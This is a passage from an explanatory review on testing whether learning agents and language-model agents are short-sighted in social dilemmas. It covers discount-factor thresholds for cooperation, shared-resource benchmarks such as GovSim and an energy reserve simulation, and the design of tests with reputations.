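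If it does, the policy is stable, meaning that further learning corrects small disturbances to the agents' estimates. Geng and colleagues prove this for Q-learning with a small learning rate and for actor-critic learning, in which the agent adjusts its action probabilities directly, using a separate value estimate.

In a one-shot donation game, an agent's action has no effect on what happens next, so the future terms cancel and cooperating is always worse than defecting by c. Mutual defection is therefore the only policy that passes the check, whatever γ is. In the repeated game, each agent observes what both players did in the previous round, and two cooperative policies can pass.

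A grim trigger player cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else. After mutual cooperation, the earlier comparison applies, so γ has to exceed 1/3 for cooperating to be the better choice. After anything else, the co-player will defect whatever the agent does, so cooperating would only reduce the agent's payoff by 1.

Win-stay, lose-shift prescribes cooperation if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defection if they did different things. An agent that defects against this policy earns 3. Both players then defect for one round, earning 0, and then return to cooperation. Over those two rounds the agent gets 3 instead of 2 + 2γ, so cooperating is better if γ is above 1/2. The general condition is γ > c/(b − c). It is stricter than the condition for grim trigger because the punishment lasts only one round. If b is only twice c, no γ below 1 satisfies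 it.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, never passes. If two tit-for-tat players have both just defected, the policy has them keep defecting and earn 0 forever. If one player instead cooperates once and then goes back to copying, the two take turns exploiting each other, and that player earns −1, 3, −1, 3 and so on. With γ above 1/3, this is worth more than 0, so the player should cooperate even though the policy says to defect. With γ below 1/3, the player should defect even after both have cooperated.

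This is consistent with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which lists tit-for-tat among the Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by switching strategy while the other keeps its own. Two tit-for-tat players never defect on each other, so what they would do after a defection doesn't affect their returns. The check used by Geng and colleagues covers every observation, including those that would never occur. A tester shouldn't expect two learners to settle on tit-for-tat, but it is still a good script for a test partner, since an agent facing it has reason to cooperate whenever γ exceeds c/b.

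### Reputation, a changing environment and group size

Defecting can hurt an agent even if it never meets the same partner twice, because later partners may learn what it did. In the reputation model of Geng and colleagues, an agent's reputation becomes good when it cooperates and bad when it defects, a rule called image scoring. Before each game, an agent sees its co-player's reputation with probability q, and otherwise assumes that the co-player is good. The candidate policy is to cooperate with good co-players and defect against bad ones.

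Defecting against a good co-player saves c now. In the next round, the new co-player sees the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. The agent can restore its reputation in that round by cooperating, so the expected loss is γqb, and the policy is stable if:

γq > c/b

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.4, γ must exceed 0.83. If q is 1/3 or less, no γ is high enough, so defection in a test doesn't show whether the agent is foresighted. If the agent might not play again, γ is also multiplied by the probability that it will. With a continuation probability of 0.9 and q at 0.4, the required γ rises to 0.93.

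This result depends on the agents in this version always defecting against bad co-players and learning only how to treat good ones. Image scoring gives an agent a bad reputation even when it defects to punish a bad co-player. An agent free to choose would lose the same γqb by punishing, so whenever the condition above holds, it would do better to cooperate with bad co-players too. Agents would then have no reason to stay good. More detailed norms avoid this by treating defection against a bad co-player as justified. Geng and colleagues tested eight well-known norms of this kind and found that all eight can sustain cooperation when γ exceeds c/b, provided agents almost always see each other's reputations.

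Cooperation can also be stable without retaliation or reputations if defecting damages the environment. Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3 in a good environment and 1.5 in a degraded one, and lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1 in both. The next round takes place in the good environment if both players cooperate, and in the degraded one if either defects. An agent that defects gains 1 now but receives 1.5 less from its co-player in the next round. Always cooperating is therefore stable if 1.5γ is greater than 1, where γ is the discount factor, or γ above about 0.67. In general, γ has to exceed c/(b₁ − b₂), where c is the amount a cooperator gives up, and b₁ and b₂ are the benefits to the other player in the good and degraded environments.

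A less forgiving policy needs only γ > c/b₁, which is γ > 1/3 in this example. Agents that follow it cooperate in the good environment and stop cooperating in the degraded one, so a single defection causes a permanent loss, much as under grim trigger.

In larger groups each agent has less influence on what happens. Geng and colleagues study a public goods game with k players, in which the group multiplies its contributions by r₁ in the good state and by a smaller number, r₂, in the degraded state. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of players who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. A lone defector keeps its contribution but adds only 1/k to the risk. Always cooperating is stable if:

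k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂)

This holds when γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1, which ensures that contributing is also worthwhile in the degraded state. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2, the limit on group size approaches 4.4 as γ approaches 1. A group of four can sustain cooperation if γ exceeds 0.75, but a group of five can't at any γ. If the players instead give up once the state has degraded, collapse is permanent, which is a much greater threat. In that case, at γ = 0.9, cooperation in the good state is stable in groups of up to 18.

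The calculations so far assume that agents almost never explore. Geng and colleagues also give formulas for higher exploration rates in some of these games. The last column of this table applies them to agents that choose at random 10 per cent of the time:

| What makes defecting costly | Condition | Required γ with b = 3, c = 1 | With 10 per cent exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | γ > c/b | above 0.33 | between 0.39 and 0.97 |
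| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | above 0.50 | above 0.65 |
| Reputation, seen with q = 0.4 | γq > c/b | above 0.83 | no formula |
| Degraded environment (b falls to 1.5), always cooperating | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | above 0.67 | above 0.74 |

The upper limit on γ for permanent retaliation means, surprisingly, that an agent can be too patient. After a breakdown, both players are supposed to defect forever. But a co-player that explores 10 per cent of the time cooperates by accident in 5 per cent of rounds, and if the agent cooperates in the same round, mutual cooperation resumes. With γ at 0.99, that chance is worth giving up 1 per round, so the agent cooperates instead of following the policy, and the threat of permanent retaliation disappears. Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't have this problem because it restores cooperation by itself. But with these payoffs, no γ is high enough to sustain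 it once agents choose at random more than about 23 per cent of the time.

### Where the thresholds can mislead

A γ above the threshold makes cooperation stable, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate. Always defecting is also stable at any γ, because no agent gains by being the only one to cooperate. Which policy the agents learn depends on where they start and how they learn.

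In the repeated-game simulations of Geng and colleagues, agents that began as defectors learned win-stay, lose-shift under favourable conditions (b = 5c and γ = 0.999). They escaped defection because each update used a limited sample of games, and random variation between samples occasionally pushed them towards cooperation. In a separate game where cooperation and defection were both stable, agents switched to cooperation faster with smaller batches and remained defectors with large ones. A tester could therefore see two patient agents defect simply because each training update used a lot of data.

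Foerster and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result with a different learning method. They trained pairs of agents to follow the gradient of their own return, with γ at 0.96, in a donation game with b = 2, c = 1, and 2 subtracted from every reward. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in this game with a γ of only 0.5, far below the agents' value. But over 50 training runs the agents averaged −1.98 per round, where mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1. Win-stay, lose-shift could not have sustained cooperation, because b is only twice c. The two experiments differ in both payoffs and learning rule, so they don't show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

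The opposite error is also possible, because agents may cooperate without having any reason to. Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners can keep cooperating in a one-shot donation game if they start with optimistic estimates and explore too little. With b = 3 and c = 1, this can happen when the exploration rate ε is below 0.42. While both agents cooperate, they rarely update their estimates for defection. If those estimates rise above the ones for cooperation, both agents defect, earn almost nothing, quickly lower the estimates and cooperate again. Defecting would have earned each of them more at every point. A scripted partner prevents this, because the partner no longer switches at the same time as the agent.

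*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) also covers cooperation among short-sighted learners. It describes a study that measured how often two Q-learners cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at different values of γ and the learning rate, which sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Cooperation was high when γ was high and the learning rate was low, but short-sighted agents still cooperated at a moderate level if they retained enough past experience.

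Raising γ doesn't always increase cooperation either. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, each playing with its four nearest neighbours. In the ordinary game, cooperation emerged when γ was high and the learning rate was low. In a second version, agents could opt out for a fixed payoff of 1. When the multiplier on contributions was between 2.13 and 2.50 in this version, cooperation peaked at an intermediate γ. At multipliers of 2.05 and 2.66, a higher γ always increased cooperation.

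Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to uncertainty. Inside that range, agents waver between defecting and opting out, which makes their neighbours' future rewards harder to predict, so giving those rewards more weight doesn't help. This explanation is a plausible reading of the agents' estimates, but the study didn't test it separately. The reversal occurs only in a narrow range of one game, and most of the results support the usual view that patience helps. Still, a developer who raises γ to get more cooperation should measure the effect at several values of γ.

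All these thresholds come from agents with small tables of estimates and a handful of possible observations. A large model trained by reinforcement learning has neither, and it starts with habits from its earlier training. A tester can still calculate whether defecting earns more reward than cooperating in a given test, since that depends on the payoffs and the partners' responses, but the calculation is much less useful for predicting what such a model will learn.

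### What naive learners overlook

Naive multi-agent training treats co-players as fixed, which *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes as assuming they stay the same between episodes. Within an episode, a naive learner can still discover that defecting leads to retaliation, because retaliation lowers its return. It misses only how its actions change the co-player's behavior in later episodes.

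Suppose the co-player currently cooperates whatever the agent does. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent's return is 20 if it cooperates and 30 if it defects, so its update moves it towards defecting. The co-player's return is then −10, so its own training moves it towards defecting too, and both end up with 0. The agent's update didn't account for this later drop. A higher γ would have made no difference, because γ weights the rounds within an episode, and the co-player changed between episodes.

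Foerster and colleagues express this with V¹(θ¹, θ²), the first agent's expected return when the two agents' policies have the adjustable parameters θ¹ and θ². A naive learner changes θ¹ to increase this value while treating θ² as fixed. But the co-player is about to change its parameters by some amount Δθ², which depends on how the first agent behaves. An agent that took this into account would instead try to increase:

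V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²(θ¹))

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sets out the same two objectives, and several training methods build on the second. In the example above, an agent using the second objective could account for what it loses by teaching its partner to defect.

The problem persists when agents can see each other's policies. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), naive learners learned to defect on each other, even though the available policies included some that reward a co-player for cooperating and are hard to exploit.

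Naive training doesn't always end in defection. Geng and colleagues' agents were also naive learners, and many of them learned to cooperate. The paper's stability check makes the same naive assumption, because it holds the other agents' policies fixed while it compares one agent's actions. Once a pair has settled on win-stay, lose-shift, retaliation occurs within the episode, so a naive learner has an incentive to keep cooperating. Cooperation is harder to reach when the partner doesn't yet retaliate or reciprocate. A naive learner then has no incentive to teach the partner to do either, and it may exploit the partner until the partner learns to defect.

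## Building a test with a resource that can run out

Overusing a shared resource always leaves less of it, whereas a cheated partner may forgive the agent. A shared resource is therefore easier to build into a test than a partner's reaction, because the tester writes the rule for what happens next. This rule needs care, since it determines whether overuse is a mistake even for the agent responsible.

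### Choosing the rules of the resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test for language models that several groups have since repeated. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 for each agent, throughout the 12 months of a run.

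Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10. The 40 tons left double to only 80, and what happens next depends on the group:

- If the agents then take half the stock every month, it stays at 80. Each of them gets 8 tons instead of 10, so over the other 11 months the overuser loses 22 tons, more than the 10 it gained.
- If they all cut back to 6 tons for one month, the lake is full again. The overuser has gained 10 tons and lost 4.
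- If they all go on taking 10 tons, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth month.

Many tests use logistic growth instead, including the resource game of Willis and colleagues and the shared energy reserve that Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated in *Draining the Energy Commons*. If S is the stock left after the last harvest, K the capacity and r the growth rate, then:

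growth = rS(1 − S/K)

Growth is slow when the stock is nearly empty and stops when the stock is full. Growth peaks at rK/4, when the stock is at half of its capacity K. With r = 2 and K = 16, the peak is 8, which is what four restrained users take in the game of Willis and colleagues. If one of them overuses the stock once, the stock recovers as soon as everyone goes back to taking half.

Under this rule, steady overuse drains the reserve slowly at first and faster later. Suppose the reserve starts at 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh), with a capacity of 60 kWh and r at 0.611. Four users together draw 11 kWh a round. Growth never exceeds 9.2 kWh a round, so the reserve loses 1.8 kWh in the first round. As the stock shrinks, it grows more slowly, so the loss rises to 6.6 kWh in the ninth round, and the reserve is empty after the tenth.

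The tester also has to decide whether the stock can recover from a collapse. In GovSim it can't, and five agents who each take 20 tons empty the lake in the first month, before their first conversation. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, name this as the main reason many models last only a month or two. Such a run shows one bad opening decision, but not whether the agents would have corrected it. To find that out, a tester can let the agents talk before the first harvest, cap early harvests, or allow an empty stock to recover. An empty energy reserve doesn't regrow, but the agents can refill it with their surplus electricity.

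The tester must also decide how much to tell the agents about the rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) don't tell their agents how actions lead to payoffs. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, its catch is proportional to that effort and to the stock, and it has to infer the rest from results. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model given the payoff rule may retrieve a familiar strategy from its training data. Hiding the rule prevents this, but an agent may then fail because it hasn't worked out how the stock regrows. A tester looking for myopia should therefore state the rules first and hide them only in a later version.

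The run also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. In the scarcest condition of the energy study, agents had to buy electricity from the grid when the reserve fell short, and at least 93 per cent of that electricity was bought in the last 12 of 24 rounds. A 12-round test would have missed almost all of it. The agents didn't know how long the run would last, which removed the incentive to empty the reserve in a known final round.

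The settings of four such tests follow. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) presents SovSim, a variant of GovSim with unequal users.

| Test | Users | Starting stock and capacity | Regrowth | Collapse | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | 5 | 100 of 100 | remainder doubles | permanent, below 5 | 12 rounds |
| Resource game of Willis and others | 4 to 256 | full, 4 per user | logistic, r = 2 | permanent, at 0 | 20 rounds |
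| Energy reserve | 4 | 30 of 60 | logistic, r from 0.611 to 0.917 | at 0, but users can refill it | 24 rounds, hidden |
| SovSim | 4 | 120 of 120 | remainder doubles | permanent, below 12 | 12 rounds |

### Four users and one user

The number of users matters most for interpreting the result, and the game of Willis and colleagues is small enough to work out why by hand. In the four-user version described earlier, the stock starts at 16. Each round, a restrained user takes an eighth of it and an intensive user takes a quarter.

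Now suppose three users always show restraint and the fourth overuses the stock in the first round only:

| Round | Stock | Overuser's harvest | Harvest had it shown restraint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 1.69 | 2 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 1.82 | 2 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 15.2 | 1.90 | 2 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 1.95 | 2 | −0.05 |
| All later rounds | rising to 16 | rising to 2 | 2 | −0.05 in total |

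The later losses add up to only about 0.7, and a γ below 1 would shrink them further. A far-sighted selfish agent would therefore overuse this stock repeatedly, though not in every round. Over 20 rounds against three restrained users, it earns 42 if it shows restraint until the last round and then takes the maximum, 46 if it takes the maximum every round, and about 50 if it takes the maximum every other round. In a much longer game, constant overuse does worst, because the stock settles at about 7.1 and the overuser's quarter comes to only 1.8 a round, less than it would get from restraint. So some overuse in a four-user test is no evidence of myopia. Taking the maximum however low the stock has fallen is better evidence, provided that enough rounds remain for the agent to gain from letting the stock recover.

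With one user and a capacity of 4, restraint still yields 2 per round and the maximum is still 4. That maximum is now the entire stock, so one act of overuse ends the game, and only the agent loses by it. Over 20 rounds, the agent earns 42 if it takes 2 per round and then everything in the last round, but only 4 if it takes everything at the start.

A tester should therefore run the same agent in both versions. An agent that drains the stock when it is alone is ignoring its own future or has misunderstood the rules. If it preserves the stock alone but overuses it in company, it can look ahead, and the likelier explanation is that it doesn't count what the others lose. It may also expect the others to take everything, in which case taking the maximum first is sensible. Three scripted users who always show restraint rule this out if the agent knows the script. (Further controls belong with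 the diagnosis of an agent's failure.)

The one-user version is an easy test, because in an open-ended game restraint is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.5. A harder version gives one agent all four users' harvests from the stock of 16. Doubling one of those harvests for a single round gains 2 but reduces later harvests by a total of 2.8, so restraint is the better choice only when γ is above about 0.85. An agent that passes the easy version but fails the harder one may be looking ahead only a few rounds.

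### A planner benchmark and four measures

A stock can also run out because no policy could have saved it, or because emptying it was the best plan. So the tester needs a planner benchmark, the best total that one decision-maker controlling every harvest could achieve. In the game of Willis and colleagues, with four users and 20 rounds, the best plan is for users to restrain their harvests until a final grab, which yields 168 in total. If everyone takes the maximum at the start, the total is 16. Willis and colleagues scale results between these two totals, so that 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 is the best.

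GovSim uses a simpler benchmark of 50 tons a month for 12 months, or 600 tons in total. A planner who knew when the game ended could reach 650 by taking all 100 tons in the last month. A group that empties the lake in the first month still scores 100/600, or 16.7 per cent, so the bottom of the scale is not zero.

The benchmark has to use the same reward as the agents. In SovSim, each agent earns a third of what it extracts plus a quarter of whatever remains in the pool. An agent that extracts 3 therefore gains 1 and loses 0.75, while the group as a whole loses 2. A planner for the group would extract nothing and earn 1,440 over 12 rounds. But SovSim's efficiency measure, which comes from GovSim, sets the ideal extraction at 60 a round. As a result, with equal users, groups of GPT-5 agents scored higher on efficiency than groups of GPT-4o agents (1.00 versus 0.81) even though they earned less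 (925 versus 1,052).

Piatti and colleagues use several measures because no single number describes a group's result, a practice they took from earlier work with small trained agents. A test should report at least:

- Survival time, the number of rounds before the stock collapses.
- Total yield, as a share of the planner benchmark.
- Overuse, the share of harvests that exceed an equal part of what the stock can replace.
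- Inequality, usually the Gini coefficient of the agents' total harvests, which is 0 when all are equal. GovSim reports equality, which is 1 minus this coefficient.

Three of the results that Curvo and colleagues obtained in the fishing game show how misleading one measure can be:

| Model | Months survived | Tons per agent (of 120) | Equality | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 | 100% | 0% |
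| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Neither survival nor equality is enough on its own to judge a model. GPT-4o did as well as GPT-4-turbo on survival, although it left 40 per cent of the sustainable catch in the lake. GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly on equality because its five agents each took 20 tons, which emptied the lake.

### GovSim and its replications

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in three mathematically identical versions of the game: the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Each group consisted of five copies of one model, and each model had five runs per version. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in one. The other ten models never did, and with most of them the resource collapsed after about a month.

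Talking helped the agents conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed conversation for the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of their runs, overuse rose by 21 or 22 per cent (the paper gives both figures). In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable limit. When a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate dropped from 53 to 33 per cent, and equality fell from 94 to 72.

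To find out why most models failed, Piatti and colleagues gave each one four sets of 150 short problems. One set covered how the resource changes, and another covered how much to harvest without a group discussion. The other two covered the sustainable limit, one stating that everyone harvests equally and the other requiring the model to form its own belief about the others. Higher scores on each set correlated with longer survival. The correlation was strongest for choosing a sustainable harvest, where scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. But even the best models chose sustainably in at most 30 per cent of these problems.

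Many of the failures may therefore have been calculation errors. A model that can't work out that the lake supports 10 tons per agent will overfish however much weight it gives to next month. The correlations don't prove this, since more capable models tend to score higher on everything, but they are a reason to test the arithmetic separately.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It told the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Average survival rose by four months. However, the prompt also supplied that amount, which many models couldn't calculate themselves. Silverio et al. (2026) concluded in *Reproducibility Study* that most of the improvement came from the number rather than the moral principle. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical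 ones.

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishing game, with three runs for each model and condition. The models from the original study passed or failed as before. Among the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all 12 months and caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent. With GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models, the fishery collapsed within about a month. When GPT-4o-mini was given the "what if everybody" prompt, the fishery lasted 12 months instead of one, and the catch rose from 20 tons to 120.

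In another version, housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unlivable. Curvo and colleagues describe the rules as mathematically equivalent to those of the lake, but eight of the 11 models they tested lasted 12 months in every run, including GPT-4o-mini and several Llama models that had emptied the lake within two months. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents tried harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. They also noticed that the agents discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake, and that people commonly share chores this way. Whatever the reason, the models' short-sightedness varied with the story, so a tester should use at least two stories with the same underlying rules.

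Results varied in mixed groups. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took 20 tons in the first month, then agreed to 10 when another agent objected, and the group lasted the full year in every run. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake was empty after a month. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents was enough to end the game after 3.7 months on average. A group would last about that long if its agents went back to taking 10 tons each without first letting the lake recover, but the averages don't show whether this happened.

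Piatti and colleagues' conclusion that only the largest models could sustain the resource no longer holds. Silverio et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller open model, could do it too. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* report that models trained for step-by-step reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. They also found that older models benefited a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

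Models that preserve a shared resource among equals may fail to do so when one user chooses last. In Borah's main comparison, where all four users had the same rights, five of six models kept the pool going in every run, and the sixth, o4-mini, did so in two runs of five. Borah then let one "king" see the others' harvests before choosing, and take as much as it liked. GPT-4o still kept the pool going in every run and o3 did so in two of five, but the other four models never did. GPT-5, which had succeeded in every run among equals, lasted 3.8 rounds on average. The others' restraint no longer protects the pool because the king can take whatever they leave.

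### Trained agents and human players

Before language models, researchers studied the same problem with small agents trained from scratch. In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), agents collected apples on a grid, each learning from its own reward. Apples regrew faster where more were left nearby, and not at all where none were left. As the agents became better at collecting, they stripped the patches and their rewards fell. Later in training they learned to use a beam that temporarily removed a rival from the game, and the apples lasted longer because fewer agents were picking them. The healthier stock was therefore not a sign that the agents had learned restraint.

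*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents in a game derived from this one. It had six trees and at most 64 apples, and a tree disappeared forever if someone took its last apple. Every group included a trained bot that always harvested greedily. One to three times per episode, each apple on a tree with more than one had a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of vanishing. Combining the three frequencies with the three probabilities gave nine scenarios, which people and GPT-4 agents played both with and without communication.

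The people left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents, which usually exhausted everything by the end. Both harvested at similar intervals, so pace alone doesn't explain the difference. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that people refrained from taking the last apple on a tree. Communication helped the people modestly and the GPT-4 agents more, but the agents still did worse than the people. In a harsher version, with slower regrowth and episodes four times as long, human groups ended with about a quarter of the apples and 60 per cent of the trees. The researchers didn't run GPT-4 agents in this version because the agents had already emptied the shorter one.

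This comparison doesn't isolate foresight. The people saw the game on a screen, while GPT-4 received a written summary of a text map, so an agent could have taken a last apple because it misjudged its surroundings. GPT-4 is also an old model, and none of these studies repeated the experiment with a newer one.

People don't always preserve a shared resource either, and an artificial agent can sometimes help them. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Nature Communications, 2025), Koster and colleagues trained an agent to divide a shared pool among human players, who could keep what they received or return some of it with interest. The agent's reward was the players' total return. It learned to be generous when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to players who had returned little. Groups earned more under this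 policy than under the simpler rules the researchers compared it with. The agent acted as a planner whose reward included everyone's later income, so its success doesn't show how a selfish user of the pool would behave.

### An energy reserve under growing scarcity

The energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues comes closest to a complete test, because they vary scarcity and calculate what both a planner and far-sighted selfish users would do. They put four copies of one model in charge of four electricity users. Each user needs 10 kWh at night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, which leaves a shortage of 2.75 kWh per user, or 11 kWh for the group. An agent can store its surplus in a private battery, add some to the shared reserve, switch off part of its demand, or draw on the reserve. It is told to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasts, and that heavy use can reduce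 the reserve's future capacity. It isn't asked to preserve the reserve or to cooperate, and it can't communicate with the other agents.

The four main conditions differed only in growth rate. From most to least abundant, peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 and 9.17 kWh a round, while demand stayed at 11 kWh a round. The main measure was the reserve gap, the average shortfall below half of the reserve's current capacity, which is the level at which regrowth is fastest. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a round below that level and 1 if it is always empty.

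| Demand divided by peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish benchmark, γ = 0.90 | Selfish benchmark, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

Each model figure is an average of ten runs. The two conditions without scarcity serve as a control, showing that the prompt doesn't make agents drain the reserve regardless of need. In the scarcest condition, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

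The planner, which maximised the service of all four users, had a gap of 0 in every condition when γ was 0.95, so the depletion was avoidable. In the selfish benchmark, called open access, each user maximises only its own service and takes the others' policies as given. This benchmark also preserved the reserve at γ = 0.95, but not at 0.90. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion in this environment, unlike in the four-user game above. The models' gaps match those of selfish users with a γ between 0.90 and 0.92, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe this behaviour as that of "impatient optimisers".

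They add that this describes the reserve's path and doesn't measure a discount factor inside the models. Limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same path. The agents also don't know how long the run will last, and an agent that doesn't discount but expects a 10 per cent chance of each round being the last has the same incentives as one with γ at 0.90. Telling the agents the continuation probability would remove this ambiguity, and a version with one user would show whether an agent can preserve a reserve that nobody else draws on.

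The benchmarks also depend on assumptions that the agents never saw. A kilowatt-hour bought from the grid counts as twice as bad as one switched off, and the benchmarks include only policies that use fixed fractions throughout the run. A different ratio could move the point at which selfish users start to drain the reserve.

In the scarcest condition, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that much of its overuse came from too little deliberation. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's gap rose to 0.463 and Grok's to 0.581, but chance could explain both increases. Faster regrowth didn't help when demand rose with it. The gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72 when r was 0.90 and demand was 16.2, again 1.2 times peak regrowth.

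### Large groups and imitation

In a larger group, less of the damage falls on the user who causes it. In the game of Willis and colleagues, capacity grows with the number of users, so overusing once still gains 2 in a larger group. But the overuser's later loss falls from about 0.7 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64. Even a far-sighted selfish agent therefore has almost no reason to hold back in a large group, so a large-group test mainly measures whether agents care about the group.

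To run such groups cheaply, Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program that plays the game. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini at a low reasoning setting. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, with 512 programs for each combination of model, strategy type and game. In the resource game, most programs' actions depended on the remaining stock rather than on what the other users did.

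Groups of only collective strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size up to 256. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even the collective ones achieved only half of the possible welfare. A test with four users would have ranked Gemini as the most robust of the three.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change their assistant. Each user had a model and an attitude, played four games, compared its payoff with that of a random other user, and was more likely to copy the other's choice if it had earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results were:

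| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |

In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. Small groups probably did better because some of them happened to consist only of collective users. Those groups earned a lot, so others copied them. In a group of 64 this almost never happens, and a selfish user nearly always earns more than the collective users in the same group. Small groups still did better when Willis and colleagues varied how strongly payoffs influenced copying, although the exact figures changed.

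These simulations show which strategies spread when users copy the successful ones, and they don't depend on any agent being short-sighted. They also assume that users can see each other's payoffs and switch freely. None of the studies described here tested the most capable models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). Larger models did better in the original GovSim, so the newest ones might preserve a resource that the tested models drained. But GPT-5's collapse under a king is a reason to also test them with unequal users.

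## Building a test with repeated partners and reputations

Overfishing a lake leaves fewer fish whether or not anyone notices who took them, but cheating a partner harms the cheater later only if someone it deals with afterwards knows about it and responds. So the tester has to decide what partners remember, what they hear about each other and how they can respond. Each of these choices can change what a far-sighted selfish agent should do.

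### Choices that determine what defecting costs

A known last round gives even far-sighted players a reason to defect from the start. The standard remedy is to end the game with a fixed probability after each round and tell the agents what that probability is. The test needs at least two such probabilities, a low one that makes the expected game long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile and a high one that makes it too short. An agent that behaves the same way under both is not responding to the expected length of the game.

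A victim can retaliate directly if it keeps the same partner. When partners change, the cheater can be punished only if its next partners learn what it did and can recognise it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed agents everybody's recent contributions to a shared project but shuffled the names every round. No agent could tell which of its current partners had free-ridden before, so none could earn an individual reputation.

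The tester also chooses who sees an agent's past conduct, how far back the record goes and how reliable it is. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes two versions of a reputation test. In one, an agent sees what its new partner did in the last three rounds. In the other, it also sees what that partner's earlier partners had done in their own games. Both versions show the raw record and leave the agent to judge it. A tester can instead score past conduct by a fixed rule and show only the score. The raw record is probably more realistic, but a model that misreads it will look short-sighted.

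If partners can refuse to play, the tester has to decide how long a refusal lasts. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, refusing a defector for one round deters it as much as win-stay, lose-shift does, so cooperating gives a higher return than defecting if γ is above 1/2. Refusing it forever deters it as much as grim trigger, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. But an agent that nobody will play with can't repair its reputation by cooperating. None of the language-model tests in this section lets an agent refuse a particular partner, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between two groups.

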